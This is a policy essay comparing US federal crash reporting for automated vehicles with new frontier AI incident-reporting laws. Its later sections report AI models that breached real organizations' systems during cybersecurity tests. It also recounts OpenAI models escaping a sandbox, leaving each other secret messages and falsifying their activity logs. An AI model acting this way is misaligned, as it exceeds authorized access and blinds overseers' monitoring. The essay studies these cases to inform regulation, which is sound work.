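# What federal crash reporting for automated vehicles suggests for incident reporting on general-purpose AI

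## The crash reporting order and the new AI incident laws

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for vehicle safety, has required certain companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving features to report crashes. It does so under Standing General Order 2021-01 (the Order), which it amended in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The Order is one of the longest-running mandatory incident reporting regimes for AI in public use. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since adopted laws that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and software agents, to report serious incidents. These laws are new, and California's first summary of the reports it has received is not due until 2027. Companies have been filing reports under the Order for more than five years, so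 it offers some evidence of how such a requirement works in practice.

### Who must report crashes

The Order binds only the companies on an attached service list, each of which becomes a "reporting entity" when NHTSA serves it with the Order. Consumers, independent dealers and government bodies have no duty to report. NHTSA served 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list had 106 in May 2026, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's request for renewed clearance to collect the reports. NHTSA expects to add about four companies a year and to remove some that close or merge.

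The service list in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, includes established car makers (Ford, General Motors, Honda), developers of driverless vehicles (Aurora, Nuro, Pony.ai) and suppliers of parts, chips and software (Bosch, Nvidia, Qualcomm). One vehicle may therefore involve several reporting entities: the firm that built the car, the firm that wrote the driving software and the firm that runs the fleet. Earlier versions of the Order could oblige all of them to report the same crash. The current version calls for one report, unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which sets out the agency's case for the collection, attributes the change to problems with duplicate reports, which added little to investigations and sometimes caused confusion about whether a crash was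 new.

The Order covers two kinds of technology, which it distinguishes by the levels of driving automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. An automated driving system (ADS) is Level 3, 4 or 5 and performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, the vehicle needs no such human while it stays within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, such as particular streets or weather. Level 5 has no such limits. A prototype counts as an ADS if its maker intends the finished product to be one, even with a safety operator behind the wheel.

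A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human must stay attentive and is still the driver, both legally and practically. Millions of vehicles have these systems, and most are privately owned. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the data, warns that a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. ADS vehicles usually carry more sensors and send more data back to the company. NHTSA sets a lower reporting threshold for ADS crashes because no human driver shares the task. It expects about 67 companies to file ADS reports each year and about 43 to file Level 2 reports.

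### From the crash to the public file

Suppose a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist at a junction. The company that runs it may learn of the crash from telemetry (data that a product sends back to its maker), a passenger's call, a local news item or a lawyer's letter. Any of these is "notice", which under the Order means information from any source, verified or not. The company's reporting deadline runs from the time it receives notice, and it cannot delay the report until it has confirmed the allegation.

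The company then has to compare what it knows with the trigger, the set of facts that makes an event reportable. Broadly, the crash must have happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States, the automation must have been in use at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and the outcome must be serious enough. A struck cyclist meets the last condition, so the company has five calendar days to complete a web form on NHTSA's portal. A minor ADS crash with some property damage can wait for a monthly report. The form has fields for the vehicle, the road, the damage, the type of automation in use and a narrative of the event. In three of the fields, the company may claim confidential business information (CBI), which it asks the agency to withhold from the public because disclosure would harm the company commercially.

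A first report of this kind is often incomplete. A manufacturer can learn from a sensor within minutes that an air bag has inflated, but not whether anyone was hurt or wearing a seat belt. If the company later receives materially new information, it must file an updated report, but NHTSA notes that it has no obligation to look for that information.

NHTSA staff use the report to decide whether to look into the crash further, and can ask the company for more data or open a defect investigation. They also read police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints, partly to check that companies are reporting what they should. Every month NHTSA releases the reports as downloadable data files, one for ADS, one for Level 2 and one for cases where the company did not state which was in use. It first removes personal information and material that companies have claimed as confidential. NHTSA generates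 only five of the fields, including a number that links several reports of the same crash. The other fields reproduce what the companies wrote, so the files are not agency findings about cause or fault.

NHTSA estimates that it will receive 9,574 submissions a year: 3,704 first reports on Level 2 crashes, 5,425 on ADS crashes and 445 updates. It estimates that each submission takes a company about two hours.

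### What the reports are for

NHTSA issued the Order to find safety defects. Federal law requires manufacturers to keep vehicles and equipment free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and to recall them if such a defect is found. ADS and Level 2 systems are legally motor vehicle equipment, so this requirement also covers driving software. Crash reports help the agency decide what to investigate. For instance, if several vehicles with the same software hit stationary objects in similar circumstances, the pattern may point to a defect that no single crash would reveal.

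NHTSA already had an early warning system for vehicle defects before 2021, and its shortcomings explain much of the Order's design. By NHTSA's account, the older rules produced quarterly reports that did not identify which vehicles had automation. A manufacturer had to report a death only if a third party had already made a claim or alleged a defect. The rules did not cover companies that operated automated vehicles unless they also qualified as manufacturers. Relevant reports often arrived too late for the agency to examine the crash while the evidence was fresh. The Order removed the need for an allegation of defect, required reports to state whether automation was in use, extended the rules to operators, and shortened the wait for reports from months to days.

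This purpose also explains what the Order leaves out. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026, after commenters asked for such changes, NHTSA replied that the Order is an early warning mechanism and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Citing the extra burden, it also declined to require reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused the reportable harm but did not. These choices may be mistaken, but they are consistent with the Order's purpose, because the agency can decide whether a crash needs investigation without knowing the crash rate, and it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. Problems arise when legislators, journalists or buyers use the published files to judge which company's cars are safer, because the Order is designed to find defects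 and is poorly suited to that comparison.

NHTSA says that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations and given it information it could act on. This is some evidence that the Order serves its own purpose, but it deserves less weight than an independent evaluation because NHTSA was describing its own programme while seeking permission to continue it.

### The frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It followed a study that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. In that study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every harmful outcome, and that governments therefore need a system for learning about harms after models are in use.

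SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer" rather than to named companies. The term generally means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, but each law defines it separately. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer qualifies as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenues together with those of their affiliates exceed $500 million, have additional duties, such as sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The duty to report incidents applies to frontier developers of any size.

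Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public may also file reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute requires only four items in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES will produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary for January 1, 2027.

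New York and Illinois were still considering bills on frontier AI when Bommasani and colleagues wrote. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It targets large frontier developers and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

In Illinois the corresponding law is SB 315, which also obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

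The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers of these models must report any "serious incident" to the AI Office within the European Commission and, as appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Providers can choose to sign a Code of Practice, which gives the details and offers one way to show that they comply with the Act.

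The two methods of deciding who must report have different weaknesses. NHTSA's list makes clear to everyone which companies must report, but a new entrant has no duty until the agency notices it. A statutory definition covers new entrants automatically, but it depends on how much computing power a training run used or will use, and the developer holds most of that information. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company falls under them.

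### How a model incident differs from a crash

A crash is a physical event with a time and a place, and the people in it usually know it happened. Bystanders may see it, police often record it, and an insurer may receive a claim. NHTSA can use this independent evidence to check whether companies are reporting fully.

A model incident may leave no such trace. The harm can be spread thinly, as when a fraudster uses a model to cheat thousands of people out of small sums. Victims may also not know that AI was involved. A hospital that loses its files to a cyberattack can see the intrusion, but not whether a model planned it. Other incidents never leave the developer's own computers. Under SB 53, for example, it is a critical safety incident if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Such an incident may harm nobody outside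 the company, and nobody outside may know about it. The nearest substitute for a police report is then an employee who speaks up, and SB 53 provides a channel for employee reports.

The California law goes further than the Order in covering a developer's internal AI systems. NHTSA requires reports only of crashes on publicly accessible roads, including crashes of prototypes under test. A company does not have to report a collision on its private track, which is arguably comparable to an incident involving a developer's internal system.

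The contrast in visibility is weaker for Level 2 systems. A police officer can record that a car hit a barrier without learning that the car was steering itself. If the vehicle sent no data and the driver did not mention the system, the crash will be missing from NHTSA's files. Automation's role can thus stay hidden even when the crash is public, much as in the hospital example above. The Level 2 record may therefore be more useful for designing an AI reporting regime than the ADS record, because ADS companies typically watch their own fleets closely.

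The two systems also differ in the number of reports. NHTSA receives thousands of crash reports a year, so it can look for patterns among fairly ordinary events. SB 53 is mainly concerned with catastrophes, which it defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. With a threshold near that level, reports should be few, and officials will have to learn what they can from each one individually. This fits the legislature's stated aim of informing authorities promptly about emerging threats so that they can respond, which is closer to issuing warnings than to looking for defects.

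The agencies that receive reports also differ in what they can do with them. If NHTSA concludes that a vehicle or its software has a safety defect, it can order a recall. SB 53 creates civil penalties for violations of its own requirements, but its reporting provisions let Cal OES only review, forward and summarize reports, not make a developer withdraw or repair a model. Bommasani and colleagues did not regard special powers as essential. In their view, existing regulators could often act on what a reporting system uncovers, and a review of those regulators' authority would show where gaps remain. This argument is persuasive for harm in a field that already has a regulator, such as medicine or banking. It is less so for a model that evades its developer's control, because it is hard to name an existing agency responsible for that. The European Commission has more power than Cal OES. Under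 the AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and may fine a provider that refuses.

The Order's results therefore depend partly on supporting powers that an AI regime may lack. The lessons from its forms, deadlines and duplicate reports apply to AI more readily than a count of the recalls that followed.

### The choices in designing a regime

Anyone drafting a reporting duty, for cars or for AI models, has to settle six questions. They are listed roughly in the order they arise, since a deadline, for example, means little until the drafter has decided which event it runs from.

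1. What triggers a report, and whether near misses count.
2. How soon the report is due, and what makes companies meet the deadline.
3. Who holds the facts, and how the recipient can obtain them when the only record is the developer's telemetry, which for an AI model means logs of inputs, outputs and actions.
4. How counts become rates. This requires an exposure denominator, i.e., the amount of use by which one divides the incidents: miles for a car, perhaps sessions or hours of agent activity for a model.
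5. What the public may see, and what companies may withhold as CBI.
6. Which legal instrument carries the duty: an agency order, a regulation or a statute.

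## Deciding which events must be reported

### The Order's trigger

The Order's conditions on place, automation and outcome use some broad definitions. NHTSA defines a "crash" as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The reporting company's vehicle does not have to hit anything. If a driverless car brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a barrier, the driverless car is involved in the crash because its braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the impact.

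The 30-second condition on automation is also broad. The current Order treats a system as engaged even if the driver only tried to switch it on during that time and the car blocked the attempt or had not yet finished taking over.

A crash meets the outcome condition, and the company has five days to report it, if it killed anyone, sent anyone to hospital for treatment, set off an air bag, or involved a vehicle striking a "vulnerable road user". That term covers anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so it includes motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists. For an ADS, a crash also qualifies if any of the vehicles had to be towed away. These outcomes count whichever vehicle or person they affect, so an air bag inflating in the other car is enough.

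ADS crashes with none of these outcomes may still fall into a lower tier, which companies report monthly. It covers crashes with property damage that the company reasonably expects to exceed $1,000. It also covers crashes with less damage if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. Level 2 systems have no lower tier. Companies must therefore report a driverless taxi that scrapes a bollard at walking pace, but a privately owned car using Level 2 assistance can do the same without a report. NHTSA expects the lower tier to supply 2,615 first reports a year, nearly half of the ADS total.

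These conditions are narrower than they were in 2021. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) listed tow-aways without limiting them to ADS vehicles. It also counted the "involvement" of a vulnerable road user, whereas the current version requires that the person be struck, and it required monthly reports of all other ADS crashes, however slight the damage. NHTSA says its 2025 revision kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations. The new damage threshold mainly removes cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary driverless car.

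### Why the definition is broad

In 2026 several commenters asked NHTSA to change its definition of a crash. One of them, Marsh (2026), objected in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that the definition includes many events manufacturers cannot influence. NHTSA kept the wording, which it described as "both broad and objective", so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements about what qualifies.

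Because the Order covers crashes whether or not the automation caused them, it can use objective criteria, such as whether an air bag inflated or an ambulance took someone to hospital. Two people with the same records should agree on these facts, and NHTSA can check a company's answer against a police report. If the Order covered only crashes that the automation had caused, a company would have to work out the cause before it knew whether to report. Finding the cause is the purpose of an investigation, and the company would have an obvious interest in the answer. The drawback of the broader rule is a large number of reports about crashes for which the automation was not to blame.

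The 30-second window works in a similar way. NHTSA justifies it by the time a handover between car and driver can take, by "mode confusion" (when a driver is unsure whether they or the car is driving), and by the need to compare reports over time. The window also lets companies file a report without first settling who was in control at the moment of impact. For example, if a car on Level 2 assistance drifts towards a barrier, the driver might grab the wheel two seconds before the collision, which may switch the system off. If reporting depended only on what was engaged at impact, the company could truthfully say that a human was driving.

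The right length for the window is less clear. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to adopt a five-second window, which international vehicle rules already use. Tesla uses five seconds in its own safety statistics. Senator Markey's office criticized that choice, arguing that dangerous behaviour by the automation can force a driver to disengage it moments before a crash. This is a good reason to have a window, but not to prefer thirty seconds to five, since a disengagement two seconds before impact would fall within both. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and just over half a mile in thirty. The longer window must include some crashes unrelated to the system, though it also covers a driver who took over after a system error and never regained control. NHTSA has said that it would welcome more data on this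 point as it works to turn the Order into a regulation. In the meantime, a longer window seems safer, because staff can set aside an irrelevant report but cannot examine one they never received.

Fixed triggers still require some judgement. Companies have to estimate the damage to apply the $1,000 test, and the Alliance points out that even a small bump can exceed that sum on a car covered in sensors. Companies also have to classify the system correctly, because tow-aways and the lower tier apply only to an ADS. NHTSA found that, under earlier versions of the Order, some companies reported ADS vehicles as Level 2 or Level 2 vehicles as ADS.

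A broad, objective trigger saves a company from arguing about causes, but the company still has to screen a great many events. The Alliance says that carmakers must review every crash they hear of, including many that never become reports. By its count, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under the older early-warning rules. Not all of these involved vehicles with driver assistance, but roughly half of new vehicles in model year 2025 offered a Level 2 system, so the number to screen is growing. The Alliance represents the companies that do this work and wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting entirely, but the burden it describes is real.

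### From gate collisions to a recall

One series of reports about Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, illustrates what this screening can produce. On May 13, 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2024), counted 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, and no injuries. The crashes included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Waymo had reported them under the Order, and the notice listed 18 report numbers that anyone could look up in the public files.

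Ten days later NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates, the earliest on December 4, 2022. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), its recall notice to NHTSA, describes what followed. During the investigation Waymo told the agency about nine more such collisions, the last on December 11, 2024, which brought the total to 16. None of them injured anyone. Waymo released improved software on November 7, 2024, and had installed it across the fleet by December 26. On May 12, 2025, it filed a recall covering 1,212 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. NHTSA closed the investigation that July without further action, citing two Waymo recalls and its own analysis of the data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*).

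It is uncertain how much of this the reports caused. Waymo says it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was updating its software when NHTSA began asking questions. The cars might have stopped hitting gates by the end of 2024 without any reporting requirement. But the reports did let an outside body see the pattern, ask for the other cases and obtain a public record of a defect. This is only one case, and it ended in a recall, so it doesn't show how many reports led to no action.

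This case is more informative about minor events. A car that hits a chain across a driveway does little damage, and none of the 16 collisions hurt anyone, so a rule that required reports only of injuries would have missed them all. Yet they exposed a weakness in how the software detected or responded to a class of objects, and a person could have been standing beside the next one. NHTSA relied on this reasoning when it issued the Order. The 2021 text quotes a court ruling that federal vehicle safety law exists to prevent serious injuries, not merely to protect people after such injuries have occurred.

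NHTSA said in 2026 that, in its experience, reports of minor "fender benders" are less likely to lead to action. The current lower tier still covers the gate collisions, however. A driverless car that hits a gate is usually the only vehicle involved, and it has struck an object, so the company must report the crash even if the damage comes to $50. NHTSA filtered minor crashes by what the automated car did as well as by the cost of repair. The Alliance's proposal to drop all ADS crashes under $1,000 would remove this distinction and exclude many collisions like those that led to the recall. For a drafter, severity of harm is therefore a poor filter on its own, because a small event in which the system did something wrong can be more informative than a serious one in which it was involved but not at fault.

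### Harms without a crash

Five of the 22 incidents in the Waymo investigation were not crashes, but events such as driving in the opposing lane near oncoming traffic or entering a construction zone. The Order did not require a report of these, so NHTSA learned of them from public sources. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints. If those figures are right, about 70 per cent of the reports concerned behaviour outside the Order's reporting requirement, a larger share than among the first 22 incidents.

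Such behaviour can be serious. In 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation after a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The Order did not require Waymo to report this unless the car hit something. In June 2026 Waymo began a recall of 3,871 driving systems because the software might drive cars into a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026). This problem closely resembles the construction-zone incidents that the agency had learned of from public sources two years earlier.

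Still, the burden NHTSA cited when it declined to add near misses is plausible. Waymo's cars alone were covering about two million miles a week in 2025, and an attentive driving system may brake or swerve many times a day. Near misses are also hard to define. A rule would have to either specify a distance or braking force, which would bring in many harmless events, or let the company decide what counted as close. NHTSA can still investigate a non-crash event that it learns about from another source, and manufacturers have a separate legal duty to tell it about safety defects.

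NHTSA had to rely on other channels for one important problem. On July 8, 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. If a car blocks an ambulance without touching it, the Order could miss the event even if a patient dies as a result. Morrison cited "multiple instances" over several months but gave no count.

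The law firm Holland & Knight, in an article republished on Mondaq (2026), described the letter as a call to action rather than a binding rule. The letter named no company and set no performance standard, but it summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month. Representative Kevin Mullin of California then introduced a bill that would require an emergency hotline answered within 30 seconds and let officials order driverless vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours.

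Unlike the near-miss problem, the emergency-crew problem would be easy to cover with an objective trigger. A company could report whenever a police officer or firefighter had to move one of its vehicles or asked its remote staff to do so. The Order has no such trigger because it lists only outcomes of crashes. A fixed list covers only the harms its drafters thought of, and the agency learned of this one anyway because fire crews and police officers saw it firsthand.

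### How the AI laws define an incident

The frontier AI laws rely much more on judgement. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which, as set out by the California State Assembly, require actual harm: unauthorized access to, alteration of, or removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes; and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, and it requires no injury. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

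Some of the statute's criteria, such as whether a person died, are as objective as any in the Order. But the statute does not define "loss of control", and it excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software unless the model "materially" contributed. Deciding whether risk has materially increased requires estimating the chance of a disaster before and after the event, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

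The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a different approach by listing events, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Any of these was a reportable safety incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A developer would start with a recognizable event and then judge the risk. Later amendments moved the Act closer to California's framework.

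The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These thresholds are lower than California's, but most depend on the word "serious", and the one for fundamental rights depends on a legal finding. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds detail, including a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

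The following table separates the elements that records could settle from those on which informed people might disagree. Illinois's SB 315 can be read the same way, by asking whether two reviewers with the same logs would agree on each element.

| Definition | Element | Observable or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The Order | Physical impact on a public road | Observable |
| The Order | System engaged within 30 seconds before the crash | Observable, if the vehicle recorded it |
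| The Order | Death, hospital transport, struck road user, air bag, tow-away (ADS only) | Observable |
| The Order | Damage expected to exceed $1,000 | Estimate |
| SB 53 | Death or bodily injury | Observable |
| SB 53 | Unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or removal | Observable, if logs exist |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model | Judgement |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Observable, but the model's contribution needs judgement |
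| SB 53 | Deception of the developer to subvert controls | Judgement |
| SB 53 | Not in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Judgement |
| SB 53 | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Judgement |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Theft or escape of model weights | Observable, if logs exist |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Critical failure of controls | Judgement |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Judgement |
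| EU AI Act | Death | Observable |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Judgement |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Judgement |
| EU AI Act | Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | Legal judgement |

### Anthropic's breaches under each definition

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 show how far apart these definitions are in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026. The company had been testing whether its models could break into simulated computer systems. It told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. In each incident, a model gained unauthorized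 access to a real organization's live systems. One model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Another published software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reported no injuries. The two organizations it had been able to reach by the time of publication had not noticed anything.

None of these events appears to be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definitions that concern model weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and neither occurred. The damage was also far below the scale of a catastrophe. The remaining definition concerns deception of the developer. Anthropic says it found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment, and that for most of each run the models took the real systems to be part of the exercise. If that is right, the models misunderstood their situation and were not deceiving anyone. The San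 Francisco news site Mission Local also concluded that the law did not cover the incidents, although no state official seems to have ruled on them.

Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed a related case in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California officials did give an answer on that case at a legislative hearing on August 10, when Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law requires a report only when there is death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

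The second reason is debatable. The statute excludes an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill. According to Mission Local, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks more like subverting a developer's monitoring than anything in Anthropic's account does. Reasonable people would dispute whether it also demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Snow gave his answer before METR published its findings.

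Anthropic's case would have been harder to decide under the New York bill of 2025. The broken isolation of the test machines could count as a critical failure of technical controls. A reviewer would then have to decide whether it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic could argue that its models used only basic techniques, that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour, and that the newest of the three models stopped on its own once it identified its target as real. A critic could point out that another of the models also identified the systems as real but continued.

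The three intrusions might meet the EU definition. Unauthorized access to a company's systems may amount to serious harm to property, and if the production data described people in the EU, the part of the definition on fundamental rights could apply through data protection law. Anthropic has not said where the organizations are or what the rows of data contained. The case for reporting is stronger under the Code of Practice, because successful intrusions are hard to describe as anything but cybersecurity breaches, although someone would still have to decide whether they were serious.

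The Order does not apply to software tests, but its method can. The equivalent of a crash would be a model gaining unauthorized access to a computer that belongs to neither the developer nor its contractors, and the equivalent of a public road would be the open internet. By that standard, all three incidents are reportable, and nobody has to decide what the model believed. Anthropic argues that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test setup than in the models' aims. This may well be right, and it matters for preventing a repeat. But a company can determine where the fault lay after it has filed the report, just as it can determine who was steering in the last seconds before a crash.

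### The case for and against triggers that need judgement

The main argument for judgement-based triggers is that nobody can list every harm in advance. NHTSA had run its reporting system for five years before it wrote to developers about emergency crews, and cars are far more familiar than general-purpose models. A clause about increased risk can cover events that its drafters did not imagine, as well as warning signs that have not yet hurt anyone. Covering warning signs matters most where the feared harm is a catastrophe, but in SB 53 only the clause on deception does so. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is defending his own legislation, and nobody can test his claim because SB 1047 never took effect.

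The main argument against them is that they require a company to judge its own case, early and with incomplete facts, when a report may bring bad publicity or an investigation. If no reports arrive, outsiders cannot tell whether the models are safe, companies are reading the law narrowly, or companies are not complying. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Penalties are also hard to impose, because a company that decided against reporting can usually point to a reasonable ground for doing so.

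Vehicle regulation already uses both kinds of trigger, and the gate collisions allow a small comparison between them. Waymo reported collisions because they met fixed criteria. It also had a duty to notify NHTSA of safety defects, which depends on judgement. By its own account, Waymo knew about the problem before May 2024 but regarded it as an area for improvement. It did not file a recall until a year later, when the repair was complete. This does not necessarily imply bad faith, because engineers improve software all the time and it is hard to say when an imperfection becomes a defect. For the same reason, regulators should not rely on such a duty alone.

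Reporting rules for AI models should therefore probably rely mainly on fixed triggers, and these should include events that injure nobody. Candidates include unauthorized access to an outsider's system, a model running on computers where its developer did not place it, and a model switching off or altering the logs that record its actions. A clause on materially increased risk can supplement this list. That clause would be easier to enforce if developers had to write down their reasons whenever they considered an event and decided not to report it, so that an official could review the decision later.

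An exclusion for testing also needs an observable boundary. Developers try to provoke dangerous behaviour every day, and reports of every success would be of little use. But an exclusion based on what a test was designed to elicit risks repeating the dispute that followed the Hugging Face breach. Excluding tests whose effects stay inside the test environment would be simpler. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents would then be reportable, while ordinary testing would not. The number of reports might be manageable, since Anthropic found its three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. But that figure comes from one company looking for one type of event, and a longer list of triggers would produce more reports.

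## Setting the deadline and making it hold

### From one day to five

Until June 2025, a company had to report a crash to NHTSA within one day if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. It then had to file an updated report within ten days, even if it had learned nothing new. Under the 2023 version of the Order, the deadline was five days if the crash qualified only because an air bag inflated or a vehicle needed towing. The remaining ADS crashes went into a monthly report, and a company with nothing to report had to file a form confirming that.

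The current version requires companies to report serious crashes within five calendar days of notice, and the lower tier of ADS crashes by the fifteenth of the following month. It drops the ten-day update and the monthly confirmation. A company now updates a report only if it receives materially new information about one of nine listed items, such as the severity of injuries or whether the automation was engaged. The update is also due by the fifteenth of the following month.

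A monthly deadline gives a company anywhere from 15 to 45 days to report, depending on when in the month it receives the information. Suppose a company hears on July 1 that one of its cars has hit a pedestrian, and reports the crash by July 6. On July 8 it learns that the pedestrian has died. The company would have had to tell NHTSA in its next update, by July 11, under the old rules, but has until August 15 under the current ones. NHTSA may well hear of the death sooner from the police or the press, but losing the ten-day update could matter more than allowing four extra days for the first report.

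NHTSA kept lower-tier reports monthly rather than quarterly because manufacturers can change these systems quickly through over-the-air updates. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which a developer may have replaced by the time a quarterly report arrives.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. A company that learned of a crash on a Friday would then have until the following Friday, rather than Wednesday. NHTSA refused, pointing out that companies can file early to avoid a weekend deadline and can add details later.

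### Testing the case against the one-day rule

In its 2026 filing, NHTSA gives three main reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at all times. The agency often did not begin its follow-up for several days. And most companies contacted NHTSA outside the reporting system as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. Commenters had also told the agency that hurried reports were more likely to be inaccurate.

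There is little benefit in requiring a report by Tuesday if nobody at the agency acts on it until Friday. The agency could read reports faster, but then it too would need more staff on call. NHTSA still sees value in getting reports within days, because it says evidence may be lost if a report takes longer than five.

The point about voluntary contact is weaker. NHTSA observed these early calls while the one-day rule was in force, when a company that called immediately was only disclosing what it would have to report the next day. A company that calls on the first day now does so four days before it has to. Early calls may continue anyway, because the company must still report by the fifth day and a serious crash on a public road usually attracts police and reporters. But NHTSA's filing doesn't say how many companies called early, or how often. It says only that "most" do, and the others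 are the ones that most need a rule. The companies also decide for themselves which crashes are noteworthy.

Much of this outside pressure is missing when an AI model causes an incident on its developer's own computers, or on the systems of an organization that has not noticed it. A developer that expects nobody else to find out has less reason to warn the regulator early. Good relations between carmakers and NHTSA are therefore weak evidence that an AI regime could rely on voluntary warnings.

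### Incidents that are still spreading

A crash is usually over in seconds. The same fault may remain in other vehicles, so delay can be harmful, but few crash reports require action within hours. An AI incident may still be under way when the developer discovers it. For instance, an agent may be using stolen credentials, or software it published may still be running on strangers' machines, as could have happened in one of the Anthropic cases. In such cases, a five-day wait would allow further harm, and NHTSA's observation that it rarely acted within a day would be a poor reason to accept that delay.

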